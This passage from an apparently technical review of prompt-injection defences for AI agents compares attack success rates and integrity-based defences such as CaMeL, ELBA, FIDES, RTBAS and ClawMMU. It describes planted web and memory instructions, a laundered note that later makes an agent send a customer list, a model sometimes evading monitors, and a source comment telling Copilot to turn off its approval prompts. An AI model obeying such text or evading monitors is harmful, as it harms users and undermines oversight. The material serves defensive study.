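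The gap between static and adaptive attacks was especially clear for two prompt-based defences. One marks part of the text for the model, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. Entrants in a public competition with over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

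Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take. These figures therefore don't estimate how often an agent will go wrong on the open web. But the ring policy depends on the reader behaving properly when someone competent is trying to mislead it, and static tests had been badly misleading about whether it would.

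### Lower rates in newer models

Models have since become much harder to mislead. As a point of comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an earlier Anthropic model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred would have been

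1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The lower result suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks, while others succeeded if the attacker kept trying. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in content an agent reads:

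| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has improved its models by training them against an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this attacker, a model that learns to find prompt injections while other models learn to resist them. In test scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, those placed in the user's own messages.

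That 0.05% and the 20.0% in the table come from tests with different attack routes, attacks and numbers of attempts. The two figures are hard to reconcile as general measures of robustness. A model can do extremely well against the attacker that helped train it and still fail fairly often against others.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's newer flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests, so failures fell about eighteenfold. But these tests use GPT-Red's automated attacks, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same general method.

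Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

They made more difference in a browser test of Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that they reduced the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, so most of the protection in that test came from the system around the model. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but 129 is a small sample. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent, at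 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that the testers missed.

### When a low rate may be enough

None of this amounts to the verification that Biba required of a program under the ring policy, and the companies do not claim that it does. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI argues that a more robust model, continual testing and live monitoring can together make the remaining risk manageable. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how automated attackers search its browser agent for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before criminals use them. OpenAI now also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run the model with tools.

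Anthropic makes a similar case for combining defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes the company's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate of injections on Opus 5 "drops to ~0" when the model's own training is combined with probes that detect injections and an automatic permission mode in Anthropic's coding tool.

A simple calculation shows where this reasoning is strongest. Let p be the chance that a hostile page misleads the agent, m the share of those failures that monitoring stops in time, and L the loss from one that gets through. The expected loss for each hostile page the agent reads is

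p(1 − m)L.

Suppose p is 0.2%, monitoring stops 90% of failures and the unwanted suite costs $300. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.1 × $300, or six cents. Many users would accept that loss to avoid booking hotels themselves, especially if they could cancel a wrong booking. They would have even less reason to worry about the notes file.

The expected loss on a $300,000 payment is $60, but anyone who suffers the loss loses the full amount. An attacker can also reach many people at once, so a rate that seems negligible to a single user may still make an attack worthwhile. If 10,000 agents read a page with the same 0.2% chance of misleading each one, it will mislead 20 on average before monitoring intervenes.

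The calculation also depends heavily on m. Monitoring has to stop an action before it takes effect. An alarm raised after the agent has sent an email is more like Biba's audit policy, which records possible corruption without preventing it. If the monitor is itself a language model that reads the hostile text, that text may mislead both the monitor and the agent. Narisetty and colleagues make this point about models that screen for injections. m would then be lowest for the attacks most likely to fool the agent.

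OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. These findings are a reason not to assume that m will stay high as models improve, though the tests do not show that a web page could make the model hide its actions.

### Hostile text that gives no orders

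The rates above mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions. A page can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence to a paper claiming that leading experts consider it the best in its field, and the agent gives the paper a higher score.

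They call resistance to this kind of influence judgment integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on the user's request q after reading data d. Let δ be an addition that should make no difference to the right answer, such as empty praise. Judgment integrity requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where d ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. The hotel agent would have to choose the same room whether or not the page called the suite "the choice of discerning travellers".

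This standard is demanding. A developer can test only some additions to a page, and it is not always clear which parts of the page should affect the decision. Praise from a genuine guest, for instance, may be useful evidence about a hotel. The standard is still narrower than Biba's requirement for the ring policy, because it does not cover false information that is relevant to the decision, such as a false room price.

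Qu and colleagues find that external controls don't close this gap either. CaMeL and Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules, restrict what the agent can do, but neither stops a flattering sentence from biasing a review the agent has permission to write.

### Testing the gates in the same way

External gates have an advantage over a trained model when the attacker wants a forbidden action, because ordinary software can refuse it however persuasive the page is. The attacker then needs another route, such as a wrong label, an action the rules already permit, or a side channel, which leaks information indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

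Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in these gates rests largely on static tests, which had already given a false picture of defences inside the model. Progent's developers, for example, reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also tried their own adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, but no standard independent test existed for systems of this kind.

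In Progent, ordinary software checks each tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes those rules and may widen them after seeing the results of earlier calls. Those results can contain hostile text. In Biba's terms, the model reads untrusted data and then changes a trusted list of permissions, as the ring policy would allow. An attacker who misleads the model can change which calls the software permits.

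Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, combined them with all the planted goals for that application, and ran the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack was a single template aimed at the rule-writing model. The table gives the attacker's average success rates.

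| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The banking result is the most convincing, because attacks fell tenfold while the agent still completed 31.9% of users' tasks. On Slack, the share of tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, so part of the reduction in attacks may have come from the agent getting less done. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, since the agent ignored the planted instructions even without it. Without those tasks, the three means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

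The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. An attack designed to beat a defence should do at least as well as a generic one, but this one did worse on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. So the 2.6% may be due as much to the attack being poor as to the gate being strong.

Repeating the experiment three times does not help much with this. The runs used the same tasks, template and model, with the model's randomness set to zero, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable under those conditions, but not what would happen with a better attack. A more capable agent might resist more of the planted instructions, or it might carry them out better. The work had not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools of this type.

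Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the result is consistent with gates being harder to beat, but don't claim to have established this. They propose testing an attack that achieves its goal using only actions the agent already has permission to take, and so would not need to fool the gate.

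## How much work refusal and demotion prevent

Gates outside the model also stop some legitimate actions. Researchers measure this by counting the tasks an agent leaves undone or the times it has to ask a person for approval. Most of the figures below come from AgentDojo, whose simulated applications cover banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

### ELBA's floating label

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) provides the most direct test of demotion. In the paper's system, ELBA, the model writes short programs in Haskell, whose types record what effects a program can have, such as writing to a file. ELBA checks each program's type before running it and rejects any program with effects the developer has not allowed. A program can also call the model again as a subagent, which reads a result and decides what to do next.

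ELBA tracks integrity with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO gives each running computation a "current label" that changes to reflect everything the computation has read. In one example, a program downloads data from phony.com and its integrity falls to that site's level. When the program then tries to write to a destination that requires the user's level, LIO stops it with an error.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a policy for AgentDojo based on the principle that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges should fall to those of the data's source. They themselves call this a "low watermark" policy and cite Biba's report.

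Demotion would soon disable an agent that did all its own reading, so ELBA can hand the reading to an isolated subagent. In the hotel task, this might work as follows:

1. The trusted parent starts a subagent in isolation and asks it to write the email to the colleague.
2. The subagent reads the hotel page, and its label falls to untrusted.
3. The subagent returns the text of the email as a sealed value with an untrusted label.
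4. The parent passes the sealed value to the mail tool without opening it, and so stays trusted.
5. The mail tool checks the recipient and the label before sending.

If the parent opened the value, it would be demoted too, as Biba's logistics program would be if it read its helper's answer. The sealed value lets the parent use the answer without reading it. The mail tool still needs a rule that accepts untrusted text, the same exception the dual-LLM pattern makes.

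ELBA's subagent keeps its tools after reading the page, unlike Willison's quarantined model, which has none. LIO checks each call against the subagent's current label, so the subagent can still do anything its lowered level permits.

### A test with compromised subagents

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks (goals an attacker tries to make the agent carry out). Pairing each user task with each injection task gives 105 cases.

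AgentDojo's ordinary attacks could not show whether the policy was useful, because all four models resisted all 105 cases in each of the three attack styles even when ELBA enforced no policy. Zhou and colleagues do not establish why. One likely reason is that the attacks use fixed, published wording, and recent models have been trained to resist planted instructions. ELBA's design may also have helped, because it gives untrusted text to a subagent under a separate "Input" heading even when its policy is off. The experiment did not include a plain agent, so it cannot separate these explanations.

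They therefore simulated a worst case. A subagent's prompt normally contains a task followed by the input data. Whenever the data contained "TODO:", the marker for one style of AgentDojo attack, the modified system removed the task and gave the subagent only the data, so the attacker's text became its only instructions. Each model ran the 105 cases seven times with the policy and seven times without it, for 735 runs in each condition.

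With the policy on, ELBA resisted all 735 injections for every model. The last column below shows the number of tasks completed with the policy divided by the number completed without it.

| Model | Injections resisted without policy | Tasks completed without policy | Tasks completed with policy | Share of tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 523 | 351 | 67% |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 557 | 312 | 56% |
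| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 558 | 338 | 61% |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 494 | 294 | 60% |

Across the four models, the policy kept 1,295 of 2,132 completed tasks, or 61%, so demotion prevented about two-fifths of the work the agents would otherwise have finished.

This overstates the loss of safe work, because AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's separately. Without the policy, Opus 4.7 completed 523 user tasks and let 735 − 425 = 310 injections succeed. These add up to 833, 98 more than the 735 runs, so in at least 98 runs the agent completed both the user's task and, by the benchmark's count, the attacker's.

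AgentDojo originally counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with the policy on as successful attacks, so the perfect security score depends on a manual review. In all 29, the agent had visited a fixed web address, which the benchmark treats as a success for the attacker but the policy allows. The policy would have stopped the agent from putting private data in the address or acting on the page's instructions afterwards. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 runs and found no security violations.

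Without the policy, a more skilful attacker might do better than these scores suggest. Replacing the prompt removes the user's task, but the model may still refuse the instructions that remain, or try to follow them and fail. With the policy on, the result depends on LIO's checks and the accuracy of the labels, not on whether the model cooperates.

For Opus 4.7 with the policy, the 95% confidence interval for tasks completed runs from 46.1% to 49.3%. This interval covers only the variation between seven runs of the same 105 cases, and a different set of tasks could give a quite different result.

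### ELBA against CaMeL

In the appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare ELBA with CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any untrusted data. They ran CaMeL themselves on the same Slack tasks with the same four models. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 21 without an attack.

| Model | ELBA without policy | ELBA with policy | CaMeL without policy | CaMeL with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
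| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Summed across models, ELBA kept 37 of 64 tasks (58%) with its policy on, and CaMeL kept 20 of 61 (33%). The two systems completed similar numbers of tasks without their policies, so most of the difference appeared when the policies were turned on.

The difference for a single model is uncertain because there are only 21 tasks. One of the 95% intervals for ELBA's lead with policies on runs from −7.4 to +34.1 percentage points. The results under AgentDojo's ordinary attacks are more certain because each style has 105 cases. ELBA completed 40 to 52 of them with its policy on, compared with 22 to 30 for CaMeL.

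An agent that can read a result before choosing its next step should complete more tasks than one that has to commit in advance. The comparison supports this, but it does not isolate the difference between demotion and refusal, because ELBA and CaMeL enforce different policies and Zhou and colleagues wrote ELBA's. They did try CaMeL in both its strict and normal modes and found almost no difference.

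The additional tasks also take longer. ELBA's total running time was about three times CaMeL's, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading data. ELBA averaged 0.13 retries per run after rejected programs, and these retries took up only 3.4% of the running time.

A restriction prevents much less work when a trusted source already has what the agent needs. In another experiment, ELBA let an agent add entries to a bibliography only if they came from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Over 100 tasks, the agent wrote 925 citations and invented no details. An ordinary agent with web search wrote 1,002, of which 19 had a wrong author, year or identifier. The restriction thus removed the errors but reduced the number of citations by about 8%. The Slack tasks are harder because they often depend on information found only in an untrusted message or web page.

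### Refusal and demotion with the same model

Costa and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They ran several designs on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same policies. One design is a basic planner whose context becomes untrusted when it reads untrusted data, much like a demoted subject. Another, Variable Passing, stores untrusted data in variables that the planner's model cannot open, which is close to refusing the read. A third design, FIDES, can also open these variables or query a quarantined model about them.

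The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The bottom row is a simple average of the four suites.

| Suite | No enforcement | Demotion | Variable Passing | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 35.2% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% |

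On average, demotion and Variable Passing prevented about the same share of tasks, but they prevented different ones. Demotion prevented no travel tasks because many of them end with actions that the policy permits in an untrusted context. On Slack it prevented more than three-quarters of the tasks, since an agent that had read one message could no longer do much with the others. The choice between refusal and demotion therefore depends heavily on what the agent has to do after reading.

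Variable Passing is more capable than strict integrity would be. Its planner never reads untrusted data but can pass it to another tool, so it can forward an email without seeing the text. The policies in these tests also did not check whether a call's arguments were trusted, so a system could complete a task while copying false information into its output. Biba's theorems would rule this out.

Some of Variable Passing's successes are also misleading. The planner sometimes guessed information it could not read, and AgentDojo gave it credit for a few tasks in which it simply stopped, so its 45.9% success rate is probably too high.

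With the policies on, none of these designs allowed a genuine injection. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because FIDES could still open untrusted variables and act on their contents. Hiding text therefore prevented most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest.

### The tasks that depend on what the page says

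Costa and colleagues also classified the tasks by how much the agent needs to know about the data it reads. In a data-independent task, the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Examples are forwarding the three latest emails, or summarising them if a quarantined model writes the summary. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to read the data before it can choose its next call. For example, the task might be to create a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request.

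| Suite | Data-independent | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The Slack suite is thus one of the hardest in which to enforce integrity, and ELBA would probably do better on office or travel tasks. By this classification, 12 of the 21 Slack tasks do not depend on the data, so an agent that completed all 12 and no others would score 57%. ELBA completed 38% to 48% with its policy on, but its policy differs from the one behind the classification, so 57% is only a rough benchmark.

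The policy causes many failures on data-dependent tasks by design. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance by scheduling a payment. The policy blocks the payment because otherwise anyone who could edit the file could choose the recipient.

FIDES's other failures had more to do with GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names. In one Slack task, it asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and this request lowered the agent's integrity. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%. Better planning can prevent failures like these, but the agent still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

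Labeling each field of a record separately can also help an agent avoid demotion. One banking task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated the amounts and dates as trusted but hid the description, which the sender of a payment can write. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password without being demoted. If the whole record had had one untrusted label, the agent would have had to read it and would then have lost permission to change the password.

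### Counting approvals instead of failures

These studies treat a blocked action as a failure, but a real agent could ask the user instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that the usual comparison is unfair to systems that enforce integrity, because researchers have tested them with no approvals allowed and compared them with an unprotected agent that can take any action. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask before consequential actions, so the unprotected agent's score assumes that someone approves all of them.

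The paper proposes two measures. Let v be the number of calls in a task that need approval. Then

- approval load = the sum of v over all successfully completed tasks;
- completion rate at k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

The rate at k = 0 shows what the agent can do alone, and the rate with no limit on k shows what it can do if a person approves every request.

The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the policy into account when it plans. Its tool descriptions include the tools' rules, and the agent tracks its own integrity. Before opening an untrusted variable, the agent must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then accept demotion or ask the user for endorsement, which lets it read the data and remain trusted.

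In one example, an untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a protected action. A demoted agent would need ten approvals, while an agent that asked the user to endorse the email would need only one. In another task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia accepts demotion because it has no protected actions left to take, so it does not interrupt the user. The same reasoning supports putting trusted writes before untrusted reads.

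The results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs, were:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Demotion; asks when a check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES; asks when a check fails | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure, even simple demotion improves on the first agent, because it completes the same tasks with fewer interruptions. Prudentia needed about seven approvals in total to complete roughly 78 of the 97 tasks. Allowing one approval per task raised its completion rate from 72.7% to 79.5%, close to its maximum.

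This benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia had a higher approval load than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). The planning also costs money. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average task cost 0.4 cents for the demoted agent, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The developers had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

The approval counts come from tests without attacks, in which the user is assumed to approve every legitimate request. They don't measure how often a tired user would approve a harmful one. They also matter less to someone who would let a well-trained model act without asking, because the unprotected agent is a realistic alternative for them and the original comparison is fair.

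Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require reading what other people have written. Prudentia blocked every attack and asked for no approvals. With o4-mini, it completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks. An ordinary agent completed 36.1%, partly because planted instructions confused it. Keeping untrusted text away from the model can make an agent more useful as well as safer when the task does not depend on that text.

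### RTBAS and selective demotion

Demotion also blocks actions that have nothing to do with the untrusted data. Once the hotel agent has read the page, it cannot send the colleague an unrelated message that the user dictated. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to avoid this by demoting the agent only for data that matters to its next step.

RTBAS divides the context into labelled regions, such as the user's message and the body of an email. Before each step, a screener picks out the regions relevant to that step. Leaving secrecy aside and using Biba's notation, RTBAS then gives the step the level

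il(step) = min{il(r) : r is a relevant region}.

RTBAS masks every region r unless il(step) ≤ il(r), and the model chooses its next tool call from what remains. If the policy requires a higher level for that call than the step has, RTBAS asks the user. Results inherit the step's level, so a summary of the hotel page remains untrusted even after RTBAS masks the page.

The condition for leaving a region visible has the same form as A3.6, strict integrity's rule for reading. In effect, RTBAS chooses a new level for each step and then applies strict integrity at that level. Zhong and colleagues present their work as information-flow control, so this comparison is an interpretation.

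The screener should find the hotel page irrelevant to the dictated message, so RTBAS masks the page and the agent sends the message as a trusted subject. The screener should find the page relevant to the booking, which makes that step untrusted, so the user has to approve the booking.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the whole context and lists the relevant regions. The other uses a small open model to measure how strongly each region influences a draft of the agent's next output, and a trained classifier turns those measurements into decisions. The classifier was about 81% accurate on test data.

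With screening, the agent may not see everything it needs. If the screener wrongly leaves out the hotel page, the agent may guess at a room. If it wrongly includes the page, the user gets an unnecessary request for approval. Zhong and colleagues argue that such mistakes can't compromise security, because the model never sees text below the step's level.

That argument is convincing for planted instructions but does not cover every kind of influence. The screener reads the hostile text, so a page might affect whether RTBAS masks it. Suppose the user wants a room only if the page lists breakfast as included. If the page's text led the screener to mask the page, the agent could book without checking. Strict integrity would block even this limited influence on the trusted agent.

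Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 629 AgentDojo attack cases. It blocked every attack that violated the policy. One planted instruction got through because it was in text the user had written, which was therefore labelled trusted. Under attack, RTBAS completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent with the language-model screener and 3% fewer with the attention-based one. Without attacks, it completed 10% and 7.4% fewer, respectively.

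The Slack suite was again the exception, with RTBAS completing 22% of tasks using the language-model screener and 33% using the attention-based one. Both scores were still better than those from demoting the agent for everything it had read or masking all untrusted data. RTBAS skipped any call that needed approval in these tests, so a user who approved such calls would have raised the scores. The attention-based screener may have had an advantage because it was trained on data from 40 AgentDojo cases.

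A separate test measured unnecessary requests for approval across 37 tasks. The tasks involved private data, so the test concerned secrecy more than integrity. Asking before every call produced an unnecessary request in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention-based screener to 6, but each screener also failed to request a necessary approval in 4 tasks.

### Comparing the figures

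Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the model and tasks stay the same. The Slack suite allows a rough comparison between studies, since several report results on it with enforcement on, no attack and no approvals.

| Design | Model | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 20.0% |
| Variable Passing (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 35.2% |
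| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 47.6% |
| RTBAS (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 22% or 33%, depending on the screener |
| CaMeL (Zhou and colleagues) | four newer models | 19% to 29% |
| ELBA (Zhou and colleagues) | four newer models | 38% to 48% |

These systems enforce different rules. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, while Zhong and colleagues marked any text from an outside source. The studies also differ in which actions they protect. A system can therefore score higher because its design is better or because its policy permits more.

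FIDES with GPT-4o did as well as ELBA with its best models, even though those models are much newer. This suggests that better models alone will not recover most of the lost Slack tasks, but the conclusion is tentative because the policies differ.

ELBA's 735-run results belong in a separate category because they come from simulated attacks in which the subagent had lost the user's task. Prudentia's unlimited-approval scores are not comparable with any figure in the table either, because they assume a person approves every request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* cites a loss of up to 30% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, much less than the two-thirds CaMeL lost in Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests. The Slack suite's many data-dependent tasks could explain much of that gap, but the models and versions of CaMeL may also have differed.

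## How the loss of trust spreads, and who may restore it

Demoting an agent protects the user's bookings and payments only while that agent is running. If the agent can save a note, edit a settings file or add to long-term memory, what it has read can reach a later agent that starts out trusted. AgentDojo can't measure this because it resets the agent's state between tasks.

### A note without a label

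Suppose the user asks the hotel agent to read the hotel's page and save a note about it, and the page gives an attacker's bank account for deposits. A week later the user opens a new session and asks the agent to pay the deposit. Under the low-water-mark policy, the outcome depends on the note's label:

| Step | Note labelled untrusted | Note with no label |
|---|---|---|
| First session: read the page | agent becomes untrusted | agent becomes untrusted |
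| First session: save the note | allowed | allowed |
| Second session: start | agent is trusted | agent is trusted |
| Second session: read the note | agent becomes untrusted | agent stays trusted |
| Second session: pay the account in the note | refused | allowed |

Biba's kernel would stop the payment whichever label the note had. The demoted agent could not write a trusted note, and reading an untrusted one would demote the second agent. A system that keeps no labels on notes allows both steps, because it in effect treats the note as untrusted when the first agent writes it and as trusted when the second agent reads it. Information then moves from an untrusted page to a trusted payment, which theorem T3.1 should rule out.

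*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in current products. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex load instruction files, tool results and conversation summaries from earlier sessions. Their harnesses, the software that runs the model and manages its memory, do not record what each piece of memory may cause the agent to do.

The agent can also disguise the attack unintentionally. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction for agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent rewrites the page in its own words and saves the result, which looks like one of its own notes. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent sends the list. Louck calls this laundering. A filter that inspects the note finds nothing suspicious, and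 the note is no longer linked to the web page.

Waiting does not seem to weaken such attacks. In Louck's tests, they succeeded against an undefended agent 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight unrelated sessions in between. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *PerMIT* that success rates on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email lies dormant in an agent's memory, did not decline over as many as 100 sessions.

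One missed label update can make a sound policy fail. Trojan Hippo includes a defence that marks a session as untrusted after it reads outside content and then blocks outgoing mail. With GLM-5 as the agent's model, attacks still succeeded in two of 20 cases in each of two memory configurations. Jiang and colleagues inspected the code and found that the email search tool recorded the untrusted read in one component, while the outgoing-mail tool checked a different one. This mismatch was present in all four successful attacks, though the logs are not enough to establish that poisoned memory caused the attacks.

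SPA, the planning system that checks every flow before it runs a tool, keeps labels on saved results. Its planner receives only a description of each result, and the value returns with its original label when the plan runs. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo with several queries per task, and attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. Turning on the information-flow checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks on, the agent still retrieved an available saved result in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without them. Most of the drop in completed tasks came from plans that passed untrusted results to actions requiring trusted ones.

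### Memory that inherits the lowest authority

ClawMMU is a design for labelling everything an agent remembers. Each piece of memory has a descriptor listing its owner, its scope (the tasks and sessions that may use it), its sources, and its authority (what the content may justify). Web pages and tool results start as Evidence, the lowest authority, which the model may read but never act on. The highest authority is Policy, for the user's own messages and content the user has approved.

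When a model derives a note m from inputs x₁ to xₙ, ClawMMU gives the note the authority

a(m) = min{a(x₁), …, a(xₙ), a(model)}.

Hu and colleagues identify this as Biba's low-water-mark policy, although it labels new memory, whereas Biba's main version lowers the reader's integrity level. The note's scope is the set of places where every one of its inputs may be used. Authority and scope therefore combine as class and compartments do in Biba's greatest lower bound.

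ClawMMU treats the model itself as an input with the authority Evidence, because planted text can steer what a model writes. Every note a model writes is therefore Evidence, even if the model has read only the user's request. Biba's policy would leave such an agent fully trusted. ClawMMU's stricter rule protects against a planted instruction that the harness failed to notice, but it also prevents the agent from recording a user's preference as trusted without the user's approval.

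In ClawMMU, reading the hotel note does not demote the agent. The agent may still propose a payment, and the harness traces the security-relevant arguments, such as the payee, to their sources. It refuses the payment because the account number came from the web page. It would also refuse an account number the model had made up, since a value with no traceable source gets the lowest authority.

This check covers the call's arguments but not the decision to make the call. A planted line might persuade the agent to pay a genuine supplier at the wrong time, using values that all have enough authority. Low-water-mark would block that payment. Hu and colleagues have a narrower rule for permissions that the user grants in advance, such as paying the rent each month. Such a permission applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context from which the agent proposes the call.

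### When an old checkpoint comes back

Biba's levels do not help when someone discovers later that a source was bad. ClawMMU lets the owner revoke it. Each item of memory has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the item. A derived note stores the counters of all its direct and indirect sources as they stood when the agent wrote it. The note remains valid only if, for every source p,

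recorded counter(p) = current counter(p).

Suppose a note summarises an invoice whose counter is 0. The owner finds that the invoice is forged and revokes it, which raises the counter to 1. When the agent next retrieves the note, the harness compares 0 with 1, stops trusting the note's descriptor and treats the note as new content from outside. This works even if copies survive in a cache or search index where the harness could not easily find and delete them.

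After a crash or a mistake, the harness can restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state. If checkpoints included the current counters, restoring one from before the revocation would set the invoice's counter back to 0, and the note would appear valid again. ClawMMU therefore keeps the current counters outside checkpoints.

Revocation does not reverse a payment the agent has already made, and Hu and colleagues leave this problem open. They have not yet implemented ClawMMU, so there are no results on how many attacks it stops or how often it would interrupt a user.

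### A permitted write that restores a permission

A change to a settings file can undo a demotion within a single session. In CVE-2025-53773, a comment in a source file contained instructions for GitHub Copilot's agent mode to turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. Copilot needed the user's approval to run terminal commands but not to write files in the project folder, including the file with the setting that controlled the prompts.

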